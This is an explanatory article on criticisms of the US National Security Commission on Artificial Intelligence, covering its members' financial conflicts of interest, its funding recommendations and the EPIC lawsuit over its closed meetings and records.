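# Criticisms of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: conflicts of interest and arms-race framing

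## The commission, its members and its recommendations

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and President on AI from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Critics, including journalists, civil-society groups, a senator and several scholars, charge that members stood to gain from their advice, that the commission did its early work in secret, and that its portrayal of China helped drive an AI arms race.

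### Mandate and appointment

Congress created the commission through section 1051 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defense policy, which the President signed on 13 August 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that later sued the commission, has summarized the terms. The commission was an independent body within the executive branch, with 15 members who would serve for as long as it existed. The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Commerce, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed the members. Congress therefore chose 12 of the 15 members, with each party choosing six.

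The original law gave the commission until 1 October 2020. The House defense bill for the following year, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), included a section to extend the commission, which ran until October 2021.

In section 1051, Congress directed the commission to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security and defense needs, and listed nine subjects for it to examine. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, these included competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, investment in research, the workforce and data sharing; two of the nine were the risks of military use and ethical concerns. A commission with that mandate was likely to recommend more AI and more money for it, whoever its members were, so the general direction of its advice is not enough to show bias.

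The commission could only advise. It had no money to distribute and no power to make rules, and it described its budget figures as initial estimates for Congress and the executive branch to consider.

### Members

NSCAI published the name of the person or committee that nominated each member, and its *Commissioner Bios* list the posts that members held around the time of the final report.

| Type of employer | Member and post | Nominator |
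|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| | Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| | Andrew Moore, head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| | Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| Philanthropy, after Google | Eric Schmidt (chair), co-founder of Schmidt Futures | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
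| Venture investing | Gilman Louie, partner at Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| | Chris Darby, chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Research institute | Steve Chien, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| | William Mark, SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
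| University | José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| | Jason Matheny, Georgetown University | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Consultancy or boards, after government | Robert Work (vice chair), former deputy secretary of defense | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| | Mignon Clyburn, former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| | Katharina McFarland, former assistant secretary of defense | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |

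Four of the fifteen commissioners worked for large companies that sell cloud computing and AI, and Schmidt brings the total to five, a third of the commission. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later served as its executive chairman. In the record of a House hearing on the final report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), subcommittee chairman James Langevin introduced him as a past technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He kept that role until 2020, so for roughly the first year of the commission's work he was still advising a company with an interest in federal AI policy.

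The two venture investors bring the count to seven. Darby is a debatable case because In-Q-Tel is a venture firm that started with the backing of the Central Intelligence Agency. Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, had since moved to a private fund. McFarland, one of the former officials, also had industry ties, as a director of the defense contractor SAIC and an adviser to Raytheon's missile business. Including her brings the count to eight, a bare majority. "Dominated by industry" is therefore fair on the widest count but exaggerated on the narrowest. Employment is also only part of the matter, because several members held investments of their own.

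Three Republican congressmen, one Democratic congressman and a defense secretary nominated the five members with ties to big technology companies.

### Recommendations

The commission delivered an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two further quarterly memoranda before approving its final report on 1 March 2021. The final report, which the members reached by consensus, was 751 pages long and made more than 100 recommendations.

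In its *Funding Recommendation Table*, NSCAI proposed doubling federal spending on AI research outside defense each year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. For comparison, Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, put the funding goals of the civilian AI program that Congress had just enacted at a little more than $1 billion for 2021.

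Some of the new money would pass through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation. The commission argued in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) that no federal body put enough into applied research, the stage between basic science and a product on the market. The foundation has its own line in the funding table, rising to $20 billion in 2026. Because the foundation would support AI along with other technologies, its line overlaps with the line for AI, and adding the two would count some of the money twice.

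Critics and supporters alike often quote a different number, $40 billion. It comes from *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report. In it, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they recommended for federal AI research "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs". They did not say there whether they meant a single sum or a yearly one, but at the House hearing Schmidt spoke of up to $40 billion in annual funding for defense and non-defense research together. This is consistent with the funding table, where $32 billion a year for civilian research and $8 billion a year for the Department of Defense add up to $40 billion. The $32 billion is therefore part of the $40 billion, and annual funding would rise to the full amount only in 2026.

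Peterson slightly overstated the $40 billion by describing it as additional spending, when it is a target for total spending. The Pentagon already spent about $1.5 billion a year on AI research, so the increase over 2021 would have been roughly $37 billion. Schmidt and Work did, however, foresee "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years", and they compared the effort to building the interstate highways.

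For computer chips they asked for "perhaps $35 billion" to revive manufacturing in the United States, on the grounds that a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. This figure covers several years, unlike the $40 billion, and less than half of it would have gone directly to factories. The chip lines in the funding table come to $34 billion:

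- $15 billion in grants for manufacturing, at an average of $3 billion per project
- $12 billion for research through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy
- $5 billion for a program on advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together
- $2 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center

The commission also wanted a shared pool of cloud computing, test facilities and training data that university researchers and small companies could use. Schmidt told the House that it was meant to give more than "the top five companies" the means to innovate. The immediate cost was small, $30 million to carry out a plan for a National AI Research Resource. The proposal still draws criticism because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing and had people on the commission.

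The commission also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the Vice President, which would do for technology what the National Security Council does for foreign and defense policy. It wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work defined this at the hearing as having the foundations in place for using AI widely across the force, which is much less than having AI in every unit. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) lists a common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands the technology, and faster purchasing among these foundations. Work also urged the Pentagon to give priority to commercial AI products, especially for administration and logistics, and the funding table has $100 million a year for buying such products for business uses.

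Much of the report has little to do with selling technology to the government. The commission proposed a center to counter foreign disinformation and a Digital Service Academy, a free university whose graduates would owe the government five years of work. EPIC, otherwise a critic, credited the commission with recommending risk assessments of federal AI systems and an independent auditor, but objected that it proposed no binding limits on AI use for Congress to enact. NSCAI's *Final Report* also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the country's interest at the time.

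### What became law

Congress passed some of the commission's recommendations before the final report was published. Langevin said at the hearing that the commission's first set of recommendations, from early 2020, had led to 13 provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Most dealt with the AI workforce. He named the four House members who had championed the package, and two of them, Smith and Thornberry, had also nominated Horvitz and Schmidt to the commission.

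NSCAI also recommended a pilot of the shared computing resource in the same early set of proposals. Congress then ordered a task force to draw up a roadmap for the resource in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as the NAIRR Task Force's *Interim Report* (2022) recounts. NSF now leads the resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models.

Congress went further on chips than the commission had asked. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, lists $39 billion in manufacturing grants, $13 billion for research and a 25% investment tax credit under the CHIPS Act. The grants alone are more than twice what the commission had proposed. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the commission. Before the final report came out, Congress had already authorized the chip programs, though it had not yet funded them, and President Biden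 had voiced support for tens of billions in aid to the industry. At most, the final report helped secure the money.

The steep rise in research spending did not happen. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the commission's $16 billion target for that year. The chip subsidies support the argument that the commission steered public money toward its members' industry much better than the more famous $32 billion does.

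### Draft bills and the successor organization

The commission's formal role was to advise, but in practice its work came closer to legislating. It supplied draft bills in an appendix to the final report, and draft executive orders for the President to sign. Stephen Lynch, who chaired the House's national security oversight subcommittee, welcomed this at the hearing. He said the text was rudimentary and could be refined a bit, but "it's all worked out, pretty much". Members of Congress could still change or ignore the drafts, and outside groups regularly give them proposed wording, but the commission had an official mandate from Congress.

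The commission also lobbied, in the everyday sense, for its proposals. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, announced that it would spend its last six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to put the recommendations into effect. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* reported that commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defense authorization act.

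The commission closed on 1 October 2021, when its legal mandate ran out. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that would continue its work and extend it to other technologies. His family's private foundation funded SCSP, and much of the commission's staff joined it. Three of the senior officials in NSCAI's *Staff List* took the top jobs: Bajraktari became president and chief executive, Michael Gable, the chief of staff, became executive vice president, and Angela Ponmakha, the director of operations, became vice president and chief of staff. Schmidt chairs the board, which has included Work, his vice chair on the commission, and Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt to the commission while in Congress.

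## Commissioners' financial interests and who stood to gain

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway how they carry out a public duty, though they may still give honest advice. Corruption, which is worse, is the abuse of a public position for private gain, such as recommending a product in return for payment. Officials must also avoid appearing to break ethics rules in the eyes of a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

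Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the public body that is supposed to oversee it. The commission regulated nobody, so the charge of capture here means that industry controlled the advice the government received on AI. Capture does not require dishonesty, since members may sincerely believe that what helps their industry helps the country.

Critics argue that members had financial interests in AI, that their recommendations made those interests more valuable, and that the interests influenced the recommendations. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

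### What the law prohibits

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in certain matters that affect their own finances. The law also counts the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, and any organization the official serves as an officer, director or trustee. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the commission's purely advisory role did not exempt its members. The law applies to special government employees, the part-time or temporary officials who sit on many advisory bodies. In a letter to the Pentagon about Schmidt, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) gave the penalties as up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 per violation.

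The prohibition applies only to a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or a distinct group, such as a single industry. It does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group.

Advisory committee members also have an exemption that the Department of Health and Human Services describes as their most significant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), they may take part in a matter that affects their employer only as part of a class. For example, a chemist at a company developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials. The exemption applies only to committees covered by FACA, the open-meetings law from which the commission unsuccessfully claimed to be exempt.

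The exemption does not cover stock. An engineer who owns $20,000 of stock in a missile contractor may not help a committee plan new missiles that the contractor could work on, unless the engineer gets a waiver or qualifies under a separate exemption for small holdings. An agency can grant a waiver if it decides the interest is too small to affect the person's integrity.

Suppose that an executive of a cloud computing company sits on an advisory commission and votes on three proposals:

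| Proposal | Type of matter | May an employee of the company vote? | May a large stockholder vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise national spending on AI research | Broad policy | Yes | Yes |
| Build a shared cloud for researchers | Unclear: broad policy, or a matter affecting cloud companies as a class | Yes, unless the company would gain in a distinct way | Only if it counts as broad policy, or with a waiver |
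| Give a contract to the executive's company | Matter involving a specific company | Only with a waiver | Only with a waiver |

The shared cloud is harder to judge. A proposal for the government to give researchers more computing power looks like broad policy, but if only a handful of companies could supply it, each might gain in a way that other companies would not. In a similar example in the regulations, a federal employee on leave from a university may not help design a grant program for jet propulsion research if the university is one of only two or three likely to win the money.

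Most of the commission's recommendations were broad policy, such as the proposal to double research spending each year, so members could obey the law and still vote for measures worth billions of dollars to their industry. Schmidt's spokespeople have replied to critics mainly by saying that he followed all the rules. That may well be true, but most critics make a broader charge than rule-breaking.

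### Google, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft

In WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who helped organize protests there against a Pentagon drone project, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". She said its proposals could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) likewise argued that companies with executives on the commission stood to profit from its recommendations.

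The four companies clearly had a financial interest. While the commission was at work, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the JEDI cloud contract, which had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. The guaranteed minimum was only $1 million, according to the notice in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense contracts valued at $7 million and above*. According to a news story reposted by SDQuebec, Google said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several winners, and Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against choosing a single vendor. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and split its replacement among all four companies in 2022.

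The companies were therefore rivals. This made it harder for any one of them to use the commission to win a particular contract, because its three competitors were also represented on it. But all four still stood to gain if the government bought more cloud computing and AI.

The companies' executives also worked on the subjects closest to their business. In spring 2019, the commission's working group on AI research had three members: Moore of Google, Horvitz of Microsoft, and Schmidt, who was still advising Google's parent company. NSCAI's *Memos Status Reports* (2020) lists no one in the group from a university or research institute, although the commission had several such members. Catz of Oracle chaired the working group on national security uses of AI, and Jassy of Amazon belonged to it. That group's remit included how agencies buy AI and how much funding they need, according to NSCAI's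 *Working Group Summaries of Conclusions* (2020). The companies therefore had a chance to influence the proposals that mattered most to them, but the records do not show how the executives used it, and the full commission had to approve the results.

How much the companies stood to gain is less certain. Whittaker's "hundreds of millions" is plausible, since the commission proposed spending $100 million a year on commercial AI products, which would add up to that within a few years. But that is a small sum for companies of this size, and they would have had to share it with others. The larger gain was indirect, because an "AI-ready" military would have to store and process much more data, and commercial cloud companies would probably get a good part of that work.

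The shared cloud for researchers, now the National AI Research Resource, could help the companies if the government rented computing power from them, or if students who learned on their systems kept using them later. It could also hurt them by helping new competitors catch up. Helping smaller competitors was the stated aim, and Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs.

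This is a fair reply to the claim that the commission simply wanted to entrench big technology companies, but it does not remove the conflict. If the government rents computers from Amazon to help Amazon's smaller competitors, it still pays Amazon. How much the companies gain depends largely on whether the government owns the machines. When NSF began a pilot of the resource in January 2024, it combined government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At that stage the companies were donating more than they were selling, so the proposal that looked most like a subsidy for them was not yet subsidizing them.

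### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt had wider interests than the other technology executives. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile in The Wire China, reported that he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock. He also sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military, had invested in the AI company Abacus.AI, and had co-founded two venture capital firms, Innovation Endeavors and Tomorrow Ventures. Critics sometimes also cite his role at Sandbox AQ, an Alphabet spinoff, but this is weak evidence of a conflict during the commission's work because he became the company's chairman in 2022, after the commission had closed.

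Schmidt was open about his ties to Google. At a 2019 commission conference, he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive, joked that he worked with and for both of them, and said he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest. The public knew much less about his other holdings. Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure form with the commission, and EPIC says such forms are usually no more than a dozen pages. When EPIC requested the commission's records, the government withheld the entire form, according to Winters. The form's length shows that Schmidt reported many interests to the government, not that he did anything wrong. Because the form is secret, nobody outside the government can compare his holdings with the commission's recommendations.

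In October 2022 Kate Kaye of Protocol, a technology news site, reported that Innovation Endeavors had invested in companies that won federal contracts while Schmidt chaired the commission, a finding Warren quoted in her letter. The companies included Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, and Rebellion. Kaye also reported that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI, but the total does not show how much of the money was his own.

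Quoting Protocol, Warren's letter said that the Air Force had selected Rebellion "to receive up to $950 million in contracts" for its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a network that connects sensors and commanders. This is technically correct but very misleading, because $950 million is the ceiling for each vendor and each is guaranteed only $1,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force issues 28 contracts worth up to nearly $1 billion each*. The Air Force first said that the vendors would split $950 million, then corrected itself. The Air Force's *ABMS moves ahead with second round of contract awards* puts the budget request for the whole program at $3.3 billion over five years.

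Rebellion joined the contract in November 2020 in a batch of 24 companies that included Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business had joined two months earlier, according to *Air Force Adds 15 Companies to $950M Joint All Domain C2 Support* (Edwards, 2020). The batches listed in *Air Force Adds 24 Vendors to $950M Joint All Domain C2 Support* (Edwards, 2020) add up to 92 companies. If the Air Force had spent the entire $3.3 billion through these contracts and divided it equally, each company would have received about $36 million. The Air Force contract that Northrop found for Rebellion in 2021 was worth $1.5 million, less than 0.2% of the $950 million ceiling.

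Northrop found no evidence that companies in which Schmidt had invested got special treatment from the government. The commission did not award contracts, and the Air Force and DARPA did not need its approval. Schmidt's conflict came from the commission's general advice that the Pentagon buy more commercial AI, because he owned part of a company that sold AI to the Pentagon.

Warren sent her letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December 2022, with ten questions to answer by 17 January. She asked, among other things:

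- whether Schmidt or other members had received waivers from ethics rules
- whether anyone had asked members to sell investments
- whether the Pentagon knew of Innovation Endeavors' stakes in its current or prospective contractors
- whether any board members had had to recuse themselves, that is, stay out of a decision
- whether the Pentagon had referred any concerns to ethics officials or its inspector general

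The answers to Warren's questions could settle whether the safeguards worked, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply. It may have been unable to answer some of the questions about the commission, because the commission was independent and received Schmidt's disclosure form itself. Warren wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", which the evidence supports. She cited press reports for the more serious allegation that he used his positions to enrich himself, and the contracts she listed do not prove it.

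### Chip subsidies

The commission's advice related more closely to Schmidt's holdings in chip companies than to Rebellion. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, traced his part in the CHIPS Act in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023). Senator Chuck Schumer said in 2019 that Schmidt had given him input on a technology funding plan that later became part of the act. In April 2021, Schmidt and a group of former security officials urged President Biden to support the plan and fund the chip industry. After the Senate passed a version that June, Schmidt said the commission had "played a big role".

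The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in chip companies including Nvidia, Micron, NXP and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and Tomorrow Ventures held nearly a million shares in the chip company Navitas. Micron and TSMC later won two of the largest grants under the act. In a July 2022 letter to the Wall Street Journal, Schmidt called the bill "vital" and did not mention any financial interest in it.

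This is the best evidence that a recommendation of the commission raised the value of a member's holdings. It also raises the most serious legal question. Chip makers are a distinct industry, so a vote to give them grants is closer to a particular matter than a vote for AI research in general. The exemption for advisory committees does not cover stock. A foundation's shares count under section 208 if the member is one of its officers, directors or trustees, although the profits go to the foundation.

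The Tech Transparency Project listed Schmidt's holdings as of around 2023, and they may have been different when the commission approved its final report in March 2021. He wrote his letter to the Journal after the commission had closed, when he was a private citizen and free to lobby. His spokesperson told the group that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

The group raised a similar concern about another commissioner, Gilman Louie. He became head of America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that an employee of Schmidt's philanthropy set up in September 2021, a month before the commission closed. Schmidt helped pay for its launch. Louie argued for the chip legislation before Congress, and the fund hoped to attract government money. The fund told the Tech Transparency Project that it had not applied for or received CHIPS Act funding, and told Northrop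 that Schmidt had no role in its investment decisions.

### The fund with Chinese AI holdings

In 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission, a foundation that he and his wife controlled put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes its money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The Tech Transparency Project found the investment in tax filings and reported it in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry While Warning U.S. of its Dangers* (2024). Hillhouse had backed many Chinese AI companies, including Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. The commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when it discussed the competition that democracies faced.

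The investment looks bad next to Schmidt's public warnings about China, but it is weak evidence that he gave advice to make money. If the commission's program had succeeded, it would, if anything, have hurt Chinese AI companies. The investment was also less than 0.1% of his estimated $20 billion fortune.

The same investigation found conduct closer to a breach of the rules. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, emailed a director at the commission to ask whom Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The director, a government employee, replied that they would be happy to help. Special government employees may not ask subordinates to use official time for private purposes. The emails do not show how much work the commission's staff did, and Schmidt could argue that meeting Chinese AI experts was also useful for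 his public role. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment.

### Whether the interests shaped the advice

No public record shows a commissioner changing a recommendation for private gain. The closest thing to direct evidence concerns the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired. Roma Laster, a Pentagon official who dealt with ethics issues for the board, said that Schmidt once asked a briefer which cloud provider a project used. When told it was Amazon, he reportedly asked whether they had considered another provider. Northrop, who repeated ProPublica's account, found no evidence that Google received preferential treatment because of Schmidt.

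Defenders can point to a July 2020 vote in which the members unanimously approved all 35 recommendations in a quarterly report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). Members from universities and research institutes, who had no cloud business to promote, voted the same way as the executives. This makes it unlikely that the companies forced through proposals that the others thought were bad.

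The commission's consensus is limited evidence that a different commission would have agreed. A group that mostly shares an outlook can reach consensus easily, especially when the members who know most about a subject prepare the proposals. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) notes that FACA calls for membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and for advice free from inappropriate influence by any special interest. None of the 15 members worked for a privacy or consumer group.

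A spokesperson for SCSP told Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, and would recuse themselves if they believed they had a conflict. These practices would have prevented the most obvious violations, but they left each commissioner to judge their own conflicts. The spokesperson did not say who had recused themselves or from what. Avoiding discussion of individual companies also does not prevent conflicts of interest when a proposal benefits a whole industry.

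The spokesperson also said that Congress and the executive branch want people like Schmidt for their expertise, and that elected officials make the final decisions. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agreed that the government cannot seal itself off from private interests without driving such people away. EPIC's lawyer John Davisson told Northrop that the group did not oppose advice from industry, but that industry had been "steering the ship".

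The need for expertise is a good reason to consult technology executives, but a much weaker reason to have one chair the working group on procurement, since executives can explain their technology as witnesses without voting on what the government should buy. It also doesn't justify keeping their investments secret. John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*, said that people who advise the government should disclose any present or future financial interests related to their recommendations. He was speaking about Schmidt's later work at SCSP, but his argument also applies to the commission.

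Schmidt's supporters believe he acts out of patriotism. Gary Rieschel, an investor who worked with him on China policy, called him "100 percent sincere". In 2017, before the commission existed, Schmidt had already called for more government spending on science, so he did not adopt the position to suit his new role. But he already had a fortune in technology stock by then, and it is impossible to tell from his record whether he would have given the same advice without it.

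## Closed meetings, the EPIC lawsuit and proposed disclosure rules

Secrecy is a separate charge from conflict of interest, since a commission can have either problem without the other. But secrecy makes a conflict much harder to judge, because outsiders have only the final text and the members' assurances. Without reading the drafts or watching the debates, they can't see who argued for a proposal and compare that with what the person owns.

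The commission held its first plenary, a meeting of all the members, on 11 March 2019 and told the public about it the next day. It held the second on 20 May and announced it nine days later. EPIC lists three more closed plenaries, on 11 July and 24 October 2019 and 15 January 2020. The commission did not publish notice of any of the five in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. By late September 2019, it had held at least 13 meetings of all kinds and received more than 100 briefings, according to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019).

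The commission had good reason to keep some of this private, since several briefings were classified. It also sought outside ideas. In July 2019 Schmidt and Work published a call for papers in War on the Rocks, a national security website, but people who answered it could not see what the commission was considering.

### What FOIA and FACA require

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already has. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 5, which protects the government's internal deliberations, and Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, mattered in this case.

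The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires a committee to announce its meetings in the Federal Register, open them to the public, and make available the documents it writes or receives, all without waiting for a request. FACA incorporates FOIA's exemptions, and a committee may close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified matters.

FACA is more useful to outsiders than FOIA when a commission is temporary. Open meetings let people object before the commission votes, while records released under FOIA may arrive after it has given its advice.

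### The lawsuit

EPIC wrote to the commission's members in February 2019, a month before their first plenary, urging them to hold public hearings. Later that month it asked the Pentagon, which had funded the commission, for records and access to meetings. It sent a similar request to the commission on 11 September. The commission acknowledged it but had released nothing by 27 September, when EPIC sued the commission, Schmidt, Bajraktari and the Pentagon.

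EPIC also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a court can issue before it decides a case, to have its FOIA requests processed immediately. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2019), government lawyers made four main arguments:

- EPIC would suffer no irreparable harm, because it could lobby for or against any resulting policy without the records.
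- Exemption 5 probably covered most of the relevant records.
- Congress had given the public no role in the commission's work, so the timing of a release could not affect its reports.
- The commission only gave advice, so it was not an "agency" and FOIA did not apply to it.

Judge Trevor McFadden refused the injunction on 16 October because EPIC had not shown irreparable harm. But he did not accept that FOIA was irrelevant, and he ordered both sides to argue that question quickly.

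He ruled for EPIC on 3 December. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in almost exactly those terms. The government wanted him to ask instead whether the commission had "substantial independent authority". It argued that a literal reading of the definition would raise a separation-of-powers problem because members of Congress had chosen most of the commissioners.

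McFadden (2019), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, answered that courts may interpret a law to avoid a constitutional problem only if its text is ambiguous, and that this text was unambiguous. Courts had developed the authority test mainly to protect the President's close advisers, and the government itself said that the President had no control over the commission. He added that Congress had exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA in the same act and could have done the same for the AI commission.

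Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, had told members in April 2019 that all messages on their official accounts were "subject to the Freedom of Information Act". EPIC later obtained his email among the correspondence of Oracle chief executive Safra Catz (Catz and Gable, *AI Commission*, 2019). Gable may just have been cautious, and his email did not bind the government's lawyers, but it is hard to argue that the December ruling surprised the commission.

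The government then argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee under FACA because the court had already ruled that it was an agency. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He reasoned that federal law has two definitions of an agency. FOIA's definition covers any establishment in the executive branch, while the narrower one in the Administrative Procedure Act covers only bodies with substantial independent authority. The earlier rulings that separated agencies from advisory committees relied on the narrower definition. The commission could not make binding decisions or compel testimony, so it met only the broader definition and could also be an advisory committee.

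Because of this reasoning, EPIC lost three claims it had brought under the Administrative Procedure Act. It still won the relief it sought in those claims through mandamus, a court order that makes officials carry out a legal duty.

The government also argued that FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. McFadden found that the members were temporary rather than permanent, because Congress had appointed them for the life of a temporary body, and that they worked intermittently rather than part-time, with full meetings every other month. If such members were exempt, he noted, the government could easily avoid FACA by hiring private citizens for a short time.

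Finally, the government argued that complying with both laws would be an absurd burden. McFadden called the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting". He ruled that the commission had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

The commission was therefore wrong about both laws, but the FACA question was open to reasonable dispute because district courts had said in several earlier decisions that an advisory committee cannot be an agency. On FOIA, by contrast, McFadden wrote that Congress "could have hardly been clearer".

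If the commission had won its argument that FACA did not apply to it, it would have lost the ethics exemption for advisory committees. Executives such as Catz and Jassy would then have had much less freedom to vote on proposals that affected cloud companies as a group.

### What the records showed

The commission began releasing records in January 2020 and made 14 releases by the end of February 2021. The releases totaled thousands of pages, according to EPIC (2021).

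The most striking document, released in March 2020, is a report on Chinese facial recognition, social scoring and surveillance. It says "mass surveillance is a killer application" for AI and that streets full of cameras are good infrastructure for smart cities. It also calls the consequences of China's AI use "draconian". EPIC describes it as an internal report, but the commission's members did not necessarily agree with it. Their final report condemned China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

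Other documents clearly came from outside the commission. One presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants, along with "sociometers", wearable devices that measure how much employees talk to each other and move around. Catz's emails include a newsletter from a former official with 40 articles and reports on the "malign behavior" of the Chinese Communist Party. She replied "Thank you!!". The newsletter is evidence only of what one commissioner was reading, and the commission's emails carried a standard notice that passing on outside material did not mean endorsing it.

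The records on European privacy law are better evidence of the commission's own views because they include emails about a criticism it published. A footnote in its November 2019 interim report sharply criticized the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The commission redacted the names of the people in the emails, so the public cannot tell whether a member with a business interest in weaker privacy rules was involved in the footnote.

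Catz's emails are mostly about scheduling, but they show the access that came with membership. In June 2019 her working group spent a day at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps. The agency invited the members to its morning intelligence briefing and a tour of its operations center. Jassy's staff at Amazon had tried to move the meeting so he could attend, but Catz refused. In July an official from a Pentagon office that studies commercial and economic issues told Catz that it "would benefit greatly from your insights", and she asked the commission's staff for more time with the official.

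A national security commission needs meetings like these to do its job, but they also gave the head of Oracle time with agencies that might buy from Oracle. Competitors without a seat on the commission did not get the same opportunity. None of these exchanges mentions Oracle's products.

The government redacted the parts of the records that would be most informative about influence. Before the May 2019 plenary, staff sent Catz three "key takeaways" and three "next steps" for her working group. The government blacked out all six under Exemption 5, along with questions that staff suggested members ask briefers. It used Exemption 6 to remove the names of staff members and outside experts. A reader can therefore see who belonged to the group and when it met, but not what Catz planned to tell the other commissioners. The commission had already released summaries of the working groups' conclusions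 in July 2020, which provide some of the missing information but do not show who argued for what.

The released records are much stronger evidence of secrecy than of self-dealing. They contain no known example of a commissioner steering a recommendation toward their own company. That is only weak evidence that it never happened, since an example would most likely appear in the redacted deliberations.

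### Public meetings and the final report

The commission held its first public plenary on 20 July 2020, 16 months after its first closed one. EPIC (2020) had reported the announcement of the public plenary two weeks earlier. The members approved the final report in March 2021 after a series of public meetings, so the public could follow the last stage of the work.

By then, some of the commission's advice was already on its way into law. The commission had made its first set of recommendations in early 2020, before it opened any plenary meetings to the public, so the lawsuit came too late for the public to see how the members had reached them.

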